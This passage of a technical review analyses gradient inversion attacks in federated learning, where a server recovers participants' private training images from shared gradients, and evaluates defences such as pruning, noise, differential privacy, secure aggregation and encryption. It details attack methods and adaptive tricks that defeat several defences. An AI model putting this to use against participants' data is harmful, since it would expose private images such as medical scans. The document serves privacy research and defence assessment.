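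The paper's PSNR figures are too high to compare with those of other attacks. An error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on pixels between 0 and 1 corresponds to 67 decibels, but the paper gives 115. Using a brightness range of 255 in the formula produces this 48-decibel difference. Chen and Campbell's PSNR figures for COPA are too high by the same amount.

### Which constraints dominate, early and late

The balance between weight constraints and gradient constraints changes with depth. The table gives both for three layers, assuming the server knows every output.

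| Layer | Input values | Weight constraints | Gradient constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, first | 150,528 | 3,211,264 | 1,728 |
| AlexNet, second | 34,992 | 93,312 | 153,600 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional | 100,352 | 100,352 | 2,359,296 |

A convolutional layer has more gradient constraints than weight constraints if each filter has more weights than positions where it is applied. In VGG-16, this is true from the eighth of the 13 convolutional layers onwards. Because of this shift, Eltaras and colleagues objected that Zhu and Blaschko had underestimated gradient constraints.

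Zhu and Blaschko's index already allows for this, since it counts every weight as a gradient constraint at any depth. R-CONV's filter condition is the same index without the output values and virtual constraints. Multiplying both sides of F ≥ H × W ÷ K² by K² and by the number of input channels shows that the layer needs at least as many weights as input values. R-CONV's advance over R-GAP is that it uses these equations when ReLU has removed many of the others.

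R-CONV's formula for the number of weight constraints contains a more consequential error. For an input of width H, padding P and stride S, the paper gives the number as ((H + 2P − K) ÷ S + 1) × F. The term in brackets is the width of the output, but it should be squared because each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of outputs. Eltaras and colleagues repeat the formula in the 2025 journal article. For VGG-16's first layer, it gives 14,336 constraints instead of 3,211,264. R-CONV recommends keeping the number of constraints below the number of input values, so this layer would count as safe by its formula, although the correct count is more than 20 times the layer's 150,528 input values.

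The VGG-16 figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the network has max pooling after every two or three convolutional layers, which discards most of the preceding layer's outputs. Chen and Campbell left pooling out of their networks, and Eltaras and colleagues list max pooling among the architectural obstacles to their attack.

### Larger images and batches

The filter condition becomes impractical as images grow. With 5×5 filters, a first layer would need 164 filters for a 64×64 image and 502 for a 112×112 image. In their 2025 extension, Eltaras and colleagues therefore use weight constraints in the early layers, which have many outputs, and gradient constraints in the later ones.

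Using gradient constraints also saves computation. Weight constraints connect all the input channels, so the server must solve for them together. In a layer like the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, that means solving one system with 100,352 unknowns. Each gradient constraint involves only one input channel, so the server can instead solve 512 separate systems with 196 unknowns each.

On a network with four convolutional layers, the combined method recovered 64×64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. At 112×112 the quality dropped but was still better than R-GAP's. The paper shows these results as pictures, without error figures. Unlike R-CONV, this version can't handle ReLU, because the early layers again depend on inverting the activation function.

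Batches cause a more serious problem. Zhu and Blaschko found that R-GAP, like the division method, returns a blend of the examples in a batch. The 2025 extension tries to separate the examples at the output layer. It assumes that each class's neuron responds mainly to one example, so that dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives that example's feature map. The server then works back to the image using only the weight constraints, because the gradients of the convolutional layers add up contributions from the whole batch.

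Eltaras and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. If the labels in a batch are random, we can calculate the expected number of images whose label no other image in the batch shares.

| Batch size | Images recovered | Expected number with an unshared label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 13.8 |
| 32 | 24 | 23.4 |
| 48 | 32 | 29.9 |

The numbers are close, so shared labels probably explain most of the failures. The approximation also gets worse with batch size, even if all labels differ. An untrained network assigns each class a probability of about 0.01. With 8 examples, a neuron returns 1.08 times its own example's feature map minus 0.08 times the average of the others. With 48, it returns 1.9 times its own minus 0.9 times the average of the others, so an image counted as recovered from a batch of 48 may still show visible traces of the other images.

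## Searching for an input whose gradient matches

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues recovered inputs to convolutional networks by gradient matching. Their attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, guesses an image, computes the gradient that the guess would have produced, and changes the guess until its gradient resembles the one the participant sent. It needs no formula for recovering a particular layer's input. It also compares the gradients of all layers at once, so a later layer's gradient can determine parts of the input that a convolutional layer's gradient does not.

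In the one-dimensional example, the gradients for x = (1, 2, 0, 3) and x′ = (0, 3, 1, 3) differ only at the output neuron, where they are (3, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 4). If the private input is x and the attacker guesses x′, the squared differences add up to 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, so the attacker can tell that x′ is wrong.

### The search loop

The attacker tries to minimise

mismatch = sum over all weights and biases of (gradient from the guess − observed gradient)²

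1. Fill a dummy image with random numbers. Do the same for a dummy label, and use softmax to turn its numbers into probabilities.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards on the dummies to get a gradient for every weight and bias.
3. Compute the mismatch.
4. Differentiate the mismatch with respect to every pixel and every label entry, and move them in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

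Unlike ordinary training, this loop changes the data and holds the weights fixed. Step 4 differentiates an expression that already contains derivatives, so it needs the network's second derivatives. ReLU is awkward here because its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid and removed the strides in a ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, with random weights. They ran L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from its recent steps, for 1,200 iterations on digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets. An earlier method based on a generative network had errors above 0.2, hardly better than a plain grey square. The attack also worked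 on the language model BERT, by searching for the lists of numbers that represent words and then looking up the word nearest to each.

"Deep Leakage from Gradients" states that the attack can happen at any time during training, but tests it only on random weights. According to Geiping and colleagues, the paper shows tangible results only for a four-layer network with smooth activations and no strides.

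### Reading the label first

The joint search for image and label often settled on the wrong label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) removed the label from the search by inferring it from the gradients. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, only the correct class's output neuron has a negative error signal (p − 1 instead of p, where p is the class's predicted probability). After ReLU or a sigmoid, the neuron's inputs cannot be negative, so the signs of the weight gradients identify the correct class even if the neuron has no bias.

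Zhao and colleagues ran both methods 1,000 times on randomly initialised small networks. The signs gave the correct label every time. The joint search found it in 89.9% of runs on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on a set of faces with 5,749 possible labels. Knowing the label also shortened the search. In one example with a face, 90 iterations gave about the same quality as 200 iterations of the joint search.

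The method is presented only for the gradient of a single example, but the signs often still identify the labels in a small batch. In an untrained network with 1,000 classes, the predicted probability of each class is about 0.001. If a batch has 64 images with different labels, the error signals for a class add up to about 0.064 − 1 = −0.936 if the class is present and 0.064 if it is absent. An attacker can then tell from the signs which classes are present, but not how many images each has.

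### Matching the direction and ignoring the size

Geiping and colleagues argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the network already fits an image, while its direction carries information about the image. They replaced the squared difference with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They also added a smoothness term, total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and replaced L-BFGS with Adam. They ran the search for up to 24,000 iterations and assumed the attacker knows the labels.

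The table gives the average PSNR in decibels (higher is better) for 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, reconstructed one at a time.

| Network | Weights | Squared difference, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with sigmoids | Random | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small network with sigmoids | Trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 20-layer ResNet | Random | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 20-layer ResNet | Trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

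The older method is far better in the setting it was designed for and worse everywhere else. In a separate test on a trained ResNet-18, the new method scored 20.1 decibels. Going back to the squared difference lowered this to 15.1, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1. Removing the smoothness term made almost no difference (20.0).

They also reconstructed ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152 and concluded that depth offers little protection. The quality varied widely. A picture of two fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan was almost unusable. Reconstructions from trained networks tended to include added features typical of the class, such as bluer feathers on a bird, and objects often moved or appeared twice.

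When Geiping and colleagues tried to reconstruct 100 CIFAR-100 images from their averaged gradient, most of the results were unrecognisable. In the five best, which they displayed, the objects are still easy to recognise. Which images can be recovered depends partly on the random starting point, so no participant can know in advance that its own image is safe.

### Why a search can end at the wrong image

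Several inputs may share one gradient. Examples are twin data, which are dimmer copies that produce the same gradient in networks without biases, and images that the network fits perfectly. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own experiments, adds that another batch can produce the same gradient if the network has fewer parameters than the batch has input values. For ResNet-18, with roughly 12 million parameters, this limit is about 80 photographs of 150,528 values each. In practice the search fails at much smaller batch sizes.

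A wrong input can also produce gradients that nearly match those of the true input. In the one-dimensional example, the filter and the output neuron (with its bias) have seven gradients in total. The cosine distance between the gradients for x and x′ is only about 0.02, although the inputs differ in three of their four values. A smoothness term can be used to choose among such near-matches, but it selects the smoothest image, which may not be the true one.

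The search can also stop before it finds a match, because the mismatch is non-convex and can have many separate low points. A batch always has separate low points when two of its images share a label. Swapping the two leaves the gradient unchanged, so both orders have zero mismatch, but a guess halfway between them consists of two copies of their average and usually does not match. Zhu and colleagues counted N! possible orders for a batch of N images, or 40,320 for eight, and found that updating all the images together converged too slowly, so they updated one at a time. Any order would reveal the images, so the many possible orders only slow the attack.

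If all labels differ and the attacker knows them, each label fixes its image's position in the batch. Geiping and colleagues used only such batches in their tests of several local steps. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, measured how shared labels affect a batch of four CIFAR-10 images. The average quality of the recovered images fell from 22.0 decibels with four different labels to 14.0 with one label for all. With one label, the gradient of each single image had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more with the gradient of the whole batch, so a single image matches the batch's gradient almost as well as all four do. Shared labels also limit the closed-form batch attack of Eltaras and colleagues.

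Du and colleagues reconstructed inputs to GoogLeNet, an older convolutional classifier, by matching only the gradients of one early block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters. The reconstruction error, measured by LPIPS, was 0.088, compared with 0.205 when they matched every gradient. The full gradient contains all the information in the block's gradient, so the worse result must come from the search rather than from missing information.

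### Measurements on trained networks

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some early attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, examined the role of batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each channel using a mean and variance. It computes these from the current batch during training and uses stored averages in inference mode. They judged the published attacks impractical against participants who update these averages, and proposed one that works in that case.

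Du and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions from 32×32 to 512×512, always with a single gradient step. The attacks did well only when the resolution was below 64×64 and the batch had fewer than 30 images. They also attacked nine convolutional networks throughout 100 rounds of training and found that the search succeeded mainly in the early rounds. For the classifier VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 decibels from about round 15.

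Guo and colleagues ran Geiping and colleagues' attack on batches of 1 to 64 images. It did worse on trained networks than on untrained ones, and worse with larger batches and larger images. A single image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 was from a ResNet-18. This contradicts the earlier finding about depth, and tuning may partly explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues used fixed settings for each dataset, while Geiping and colleagues warn that the best settings depend on the case and that failure with default settings does not prove security.

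Reconstruction also gets worse when the participant takes several local steps. With four CIFAR-10 images in one batch, Du and colleagues' LPIPS rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. They treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable, a much stricter threshold than other attacks' LPIPS scores would suggest, so the scales are probably not comparable. Guo and colleagues got only 11.5 to 15.2 decibels on CIFAR-100 after one to five local epochs, even when the server had the participant's training settings and could simulate them. Geiping and colleagues found that 100 steps did no harm, but they used one image and a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the weights hardly move.

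The most sceptical measurements come from Valadi and colleagues, who first strengthened the attack. A server can often compute the exact batch statistics that a participant used, because the stored average changes by a fixed rule: new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × batch. If the server sent out a mean of 0.50 and gets back 0.53, the batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.8. The search can then favour images with the same statistics. These are their results for convolutional networks:

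| Network | Data | Participant's mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | 16 images, CIFAR-10 | Training | Recognisable |
| ResNet-18, original order | 16 images, CIFAR-10 | Training | No meaningful content |
| ResNet-18, original order | 16 images, CIFAR-10 | Inference | Recognisable |
| ConvNeXt-T, a modern classifier | 1 image, ImageNet | Training | Weak traces of colour |
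| RetinaNet, an object detector | 1 image | Either | Noise |
| YOLOv8-nano, an object detector | 1 image | Training | Noise |
| YOLOv8-nano | 1 image | Inference | Faint structure |

The two versions of ResNet-18 have the same depth, width and capacity, so their different results come from the order of operations. Among the ImageNet networks, only Swin-T, a transformer, leaked recognisable structure from one image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to noise.

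To find out why searches fail, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image. At each point they compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors they tested in training mode, one of the random steps lowered the mismatch more than the step towards the image at 88% to 97% of the points, so the mismatch can't guide a search from noise to the image. On a version of ConvNeXt-T adapted to CIFAR-10, the step towards the image almost always won, but the attack still failed. Its result was only as good as its starting point, which suggests that many images match about equally well.

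They conclude that gradient matching without a learned model of the data is unlikely to work against modern image networks, even when the gradient comes from a single image. They tested only one target image per setting, and for the ImageNet networks they chose that image because it had leaked from Swin-T. Their conclusion also excludes the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the vulnerable cases and may matter more to hospitals than the networks it covers.

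### Adding a model of what images look like

An attacker can narrow the search with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The recovered image may then reflect what the generator learned instead of the participant's data. Guo and colleagues tested one such attack by replacing the real gradient with random noise. The attack still produced convincing images of the right class because it had the label.

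Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, search over the pixels directly and use the generator only as a penalty. Their generator learns in which direction, and how far, to move a noisy image to make it realistic, and the search penalises images that the generator would move a long way. The generator was pre-trained on data unrelated to the private images, so the attacker doesn't need a collection of similar images. When the client takes several local training steps, they compute the guess's gradient at a point between the weights the server sent and the weights it got back. They report that the attack stays effective at later stages of training and with larger batches. Valadi and colleagues' negative results do not cover attacks of this kind.

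### Cost and assumptions compared with closed-form attacks

Each iteration of the search requires a double backward pass through the whole network. Valadi and colleagues estimate about 10,000 iterations for one run and about 100,000 for a full attack with tuning. Recovering the input by division takes only one operation per input value, and solving a convolutional network layer by layer took seconds in Eltaras and colleagues' tests.

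Gradient matching works on almost any architecture. It does not require a fully connected layer, a minimum number of filters or an invertible activation function, and it can still work with pooling, though the search is harder. But the attacker has to know or guess the batch size, usually needs the labels, and relies on the data being smooth or otherwise predictable. A close gradient match also does not prove that the recovered image is right, whereas an attacker using *SPEAR* can check the answer against the zeros in the error signals.

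Some surveys understate what closed-form attacks can do. Du and colleagues write that an honest-but-curious server can use them to recover only a single image from a shallow model, and Valadi and colleagues list the Cocktail Party Attack among those that need a malicious server. But *SPEAR* recovers batches of 20 images exactly without any tampering, and the Cocktail Party Attack separated 1,024 feature vectors from an unaltered VGG-16. The failures of gradient matching are therefore reassuring for networks like ResNet and ConvNeXt, which average their last feature map and have only a small output layer, but much less so for networks that pass their feature map to a wide fully connected layer.

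## What defences do to the division and to its successors

The division method needs a weight gradient and the bias gradient from the same neuron. Removing the biases blocks it, but the server still recovers each input up to scale and sign. R-GAP, Zhu and Blaschko's layer-by-layer attack, needs no biases, and the Cocktail Party Attack separates mixed images using only weight gradients.

Another defence that needs little computation is for each participant to change its learning rate at random. This has no effect on the division, because the learning rate cancels. Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, add that it also doesn't stop a search that compares only the direction of gradients.

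### Changing the architecture

Zhu and Blaschko used their rank index, which counts missing equations layer by layer, to look for a change that would make a ResNet-18 harder to attack. Removing the skip connection from the third residual block raises the index substantially. They trained the original and the altered network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and attacked both with Geiping and colleagues' search. The altered network classified images at least as well as the original, and the attack's reconstruction error rose nearly threefold. As a control, they instead removed the skip connection from the eighth block, which barely changes the index, and the error stayed about the same.

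A threefold rise in squared error lowers the PSNR by less than 5 decibels, so the defence weakens the attack without preventing it. The defence also leaves the final fully connected layer unchanged, where the division still returns the averaged feature map.

PRECODE, another defence, inserts a block before the output layer that replaces the features with a random sample drawn around them. An ordinary search fails because the random numbers are unknown. When Luo and colleagues searched for the random numbers together with the image, the PSNR on MNIST rose from 3.6 to 57.4 decibels. On CIFAR-10 their reconstructions were essentially exact, whereas the same network without the defence gave only 23.9 decibels. This is probably because the block consists of fully connected layers, which expose their inputs.

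### Sending only some of the gradients

Pruning sets the smallest gradients to zero before sending. Suppose a layer has two neurons that receive the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with error signals 1.2 and −2.8. The gradients, with the bias last, are (0.24, 0.6, 1.08, 1.2) and (−0.56, −1.4, −2.52, −2.8). If the participant drops the smaller half of these eight numbers, the second neuron keeps −1.4, −2.52 and −2.8, and dividing the first two by −2.8 still returns 0.5 and 0.9. The server can also infer that the missing value is below 1.2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.43, because 1.2 is the smallest gradient that survived. In a wide layer, the neuron with the largest error signal loses only the darkest pixels, so pruning does little to protect a single image.

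Zhu and colleagues tested pruning as a defence against gradient matching. Dropping up to 10% of the gradients had almost no effect, dropping 20% left visible artefacts in the recovered images, and dropping more made them unrecognisable. Since earlier work had compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy, they recommended pruning as a practical defence.

Later attacks worked even when most of an update's entries had been set to zero. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022), Yue, Jin and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from updates in which 95% of the entries were zero. Each update came from five local epochs of training on 16 ImageNet images at 128×128 pixels. The attack searches for a 32×32 version of each image, which reduces the unknowns per image from 49,152 to 3,072. A second network, trained on other ImageNet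 photographs, then sharpens the result. Some fine detail may therefore come from that network, but the coarse image it sharpens comes from the update.

Luo and colleagues used a simpler remedy. The attacker can tell from the zeros which entries the participant dropped, so it drops the same entries from the gradient of its own guess and compares the rest. The table gives their MNIST results, with PSNR in decibels.

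| Defence | What the participant does | Standard search | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Drops the smallest 90% | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria | Drops 80% of the gradients in the fully connected layers | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual pruning | Drops the smallest 75% and the largest 5% | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| CENSOR | Sends a random direction orthogonal to the true gradient, in the first five epochs | 8.2 | 16.4 |

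Soteria targets the division at the layer after the convolutions. It alters the feature values that would help most in rebuilding the image, so the division returns an incomplete feature map. It leaves the gradients of the convolutional layers intact, and the adapted search relies on them. Dual pruning removes the largest gradients, which for one image include the bias gradients of the neurons with the strongest error signals. The server can instead use neurons with moderate error signals. Against CENSOR, the attacker waits until the sixth epoch. Luo and colleagues found that keeping CENSOR on throughout training would seriously reduce the model's accuracy.

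Layer-by-layer attacks lose one equation for every pruned weight. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 23.5 weights per input value, so if pruning were spread evenly across layers, removing 90% would still leave more than two equations for each unknown. The early layers have too few weights even without pruning, so there the attacks rely on the layers' outputs instead.

### Keeping only the main components

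Luo and colleagues concluded from these failures that a defence should change every gradient irreversibly. SVDefense writes each layer's gradient matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and sends only the largest few. A participant whose data come mostly from one class sends fewer of them, because such participants are easier to attack.

On CIFAR-10, this lowered the PSNR from 23.9 to 12.5 decibels, about the same as with Gaussian noise (12.8), and Luo and colleagues report better accuracy than with the noise. But the method does not protect a single example, because the gradient of a fully connected layer then already has rank one. The largest component is the whole gradient, so the server can recover the input exactly, or up to scale if it lacks the biases. With a batch, the rows that arrive are still mixtures of the examples, but there are fewer independent mixtures than examples, so methods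 like *SPEAR* cannot separate all the examples.

### Sending fewer digits

Half precision stores a number in 16 bits instead of 32. The two common formats round by at most about 0.05% and 0.4%, so a ratio of two gradients is off by less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues found that neither format stopped their search.

Rounding gradients to eight-bit integers stopped the attack in "Deep Leakage from Gradients" but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 53.7%. The same rounding would hardly hinder the division of a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. If the layer's gradients are scaled so that the largest becomes 127, dividing the gradients of the neuron with the largest error signal recovers each pixel to within half a step, or 0.4% of the brightness range. With three bits, the same neuron still gives four shades of grey, and the gradients of other neurons round at different brightness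 levels, which narrows the possible pixel values further. Yue and colleagues also recovered photographs from three-bit updates to a convolutional network.

The extreme case is to send only the signs of the gradient entries. For a single example, the server then gets the same silhouette or two-tone picture as from a first step of Adam. Yue and colleagues reconstructed the main objects in photographs from signs alone, though with reduced contrast.

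### Adding noise

Zhu and colleagues added random noise to every gradient and measured both the accuracy on CIFAR-100 and whether their search still produced recognisable images.

| Change to the gradients | Accuracy | Did it stop the search? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻⁴ | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻³ | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻² | 45.3% | Yes |
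| Gaussian noise, variance 10⁻¹ | 1% or less | Yes |
| Laplacian noise, variance 10⁻² | 46.2% | Yes |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

No level of noise in the table both stopped the search and left a usable model.

For the division, the noise matters only relative to the size of the error signals. A variance of 10⁻³ corresponds to a typical error of 0.03 in each gradient. With an error signal of 1.2, each recovered pixel is off by about 0.03, which is hardly visible. Even at a variance of 10⁻², where the search failed, the pixels would be off by only about 0.1. With an error signal of 0.1, a variance of 10⁻³ ruins any single copy, because each pixel is off by more than 0.3. But a weighted average of the copies from 128 neurons with error signals of that size reduces the error to about 0.03. Noise of fixed strength therefore protects best late in training,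 when most error signals are small.

The exact attacks are more fragile. Noise fills in the zeros that SPEAR relies on and hides the rank it uses to find the batch size. R-GAP amplifies the noise at each layer.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what an observer sees. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes of training. A training procedure M satisfies the definition if

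P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + a,

where a is a tiny allowance that the literature usually writes as δ (it has nothing to do with the error signal). At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is 2.7, so an observer can hardly tell whether the record was in the data. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use a common grading that calls ε up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable and anything higher weak.

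The standard way to train like this is DP-SGD:

1. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. If it is longer than a limit C, shorten it to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every entry. The number σ is the noise multiplier.

*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) describes the federated version, in which participants clip their updates and add noise before sending them. This order is essential if the server is the attacker, because noise the server adds itself cannot hide anything from it.

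Clipping alone does not affect the division for a single example, because it multiplies all of that example's gradients by the same factor, which cancels. In a batch, it only changes the proportions in which the inputs are mixed.

Clipping each example's gradient to length C limits the signal that noise with standard deviation σ × C must mask. A first-layer gradient for one example has length |δ| × √(1 + |x|²), where |δ| is the length of the vector of error signals and |x| is the length of the input. For a 32×32 colour image with typical pixel values around 0.5, the square root is about 28, so after clipping |δ| is at most about C ÷ 28. If the server combines the copies from all neurons as well as possible, the error per pixel is σ × C ÷ |δ|, which is at least about 28σ. With σ = 1, the server can learn practically nothing about a pixel from one update. For an error of 0.1, σ would have to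 be below 0.004.

Bouros and Liavas found a similar limit for searches. They attacked batches of 32 images and measured the strength of the clipped gradient relative to the noise in decibels. At 0 decibels the two have equal energy, and at −15 decibels the noise has about 32 times the energy of the gradient. Some CIFAR-10 images remained recognisable down to about 0 decibels in a fully connected network (a noise multiplier of 0.0046), and some ImageNet images down to about −15 decibels in VGG-16 (a noise multiplier of 0.0026). Between 0 and 15 decibels, a search that penalised images far from the subspace given by the gradients generally beat both the plain search and the Cocktail Party Attack. Noise harmed the Cocktail Party Attack most.

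Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that such noise may give only weak formal guarantees. A single full-batch step with a multiplier of 0.0046 has an ε above 20,000, which is practically no guarantee. A multiplier of 1 would put their fully connected network at about −47 decibels, far below anything they tested. They also added noise only when collecting gradients from normally trained networks, so they did not measure how much training with noise would reduce accuracy.

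Many noisy updates leak more about a training example than one does, because an attacker can average out the noise. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) assumed an attacker who sees every noisy gradient during training and knows every training example except the target. Even so, their search for the target began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. They also found that DP-SGD settings with the same ε can have quite different reconstruction rates.

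Because a failed attack does not rule out a better one, Bourne and Allison derive a lower bound on the average error of every possible attack. They first calculate a limit on the number of bits that training can reveal about a record, using only the noise multipliers and how often each record enters a batch. Then they estimate how unpredictable the images are to begin with. For a block of k image values, the guaranteed error roughly halves with every k bits revealed. They express the bound as a ratio, where 1 means that no attacker can do better than guess the average image. On four image datasets, the bound still guaranteed some error at ε above 10. It covers an attacker as well informed as the one in Hayes and colleagues' tests, but it is an average over images, so an individual image may be easier to recover.

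*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies the much simpler case of linear regression, with an attacker who sees only the final model. It finds an abrupt threshold for reconstruction at a privacy parameter that grows with the dimension of the problem. This is consistent with the idea that a record with many independent values takes many bits to reconstruct.

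Yue and colleagues are more pessimistic. With differentially private noise at 0 decibels, they recovered most of the structure in photographs. At −20 decibels some structure was still visible, although the model's accuracy had dropped severely. Their ε values can't be used to judge how strong this protection was, because they pair the weakest noise with ε = 1.0 and the strongest with ε = 108, when stronger noise should give a smaller ε.

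A method labelled "differentially private" does not necessarily add noise to the gradients either. *Differential Privacy* (2025) compares DP-SGD with a variant that replaces the noise with a penalty on the weights. In its example, DP-SGD prevented the reconstruction, but the variant allowed one practically identical to the unprotected one. A penalty that depends only on the weights does not stop a server that knows them, as with ordinary weight decay.

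### Adding up updates before the server sees them

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of many participants' updates but no single update. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two participants have values of 0.8 and −0.3 and agree on 5.1, they send 5.9 and −5.4. The server can add these to get 0.5, but it can't work out either participant's original value.

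Zhu and colleagues object that the protocol requires integers and so does not suit most convolutional networks. Participants can work around this requirement by rounding each gradient to a multiple of a small step.

The sum has the same form as the gradient of one large batch, so the division returns a mixture of all the participants' examples. How much this helps depends on the number of participants. A hundred phones with 32 images each produce a batch of 3,200, which is too large for the exact methods and larger than any batch the Cocktail Party Attack has separated. Five hospitals with 32 images each produce a batch of 160, fewer than the 1,024 feature vectors that attack separated from VGG-16. Larger sums don't prevent accidental isolation, which exposed about as many film reviews in a batch of 200 as in one of 50. The server would no longer know which participant a recovered example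 came from, although a medical scan or a message may identify its owner anyway.

Yue and colleagues also cite studies that recovered individual gradients despite secure aggregation. A server that alters the model can still recover one image from a very large sum of updates, as Fowl and colleagues did with their narrow bin.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise each participant must add for differential privacy. The sum of independent noise from 100 participants has ten times the standard deviation of one participant's noise, so each needs to add only a tenth of what it would need alone. The server sees only the sum, never the individual updates with so little noise.

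### Encrypting the updates

Phong and colleagues proposed additively homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The participants, who hold the key, encrypt their gradients. The server adds these to the encrypted weights, and the participants download and decrypt the result. The server has only encrypted gradients, so it cannot divide, match or separate their values. Training uses the same sums as it would without encryption, so accuracy does not suffer.

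Encrypting gradients makes messages larger. Encrypted gradients took 2.40 to 2.47 times as much communication as plain ones with a lattice-based scheme, and 2.93 times as much with Paillier, an older scheme. A 40 MB update would grow to nearly 100 MB with the lattice-based scheme, or to 117 MB with Paillier. Phong and colleagues call the overhead tolerable, while Luo and colleagues consider encryption too demanding for small devices. Both can be right, since a hospital with a fixed line can handle overhead that a phone cannot.

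Encryption protects only against the server, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Anyone who holds the key can read the model before and after each round. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the change in the model and apply the division to the other hospital's update, and secure aggregation does not prevent this.
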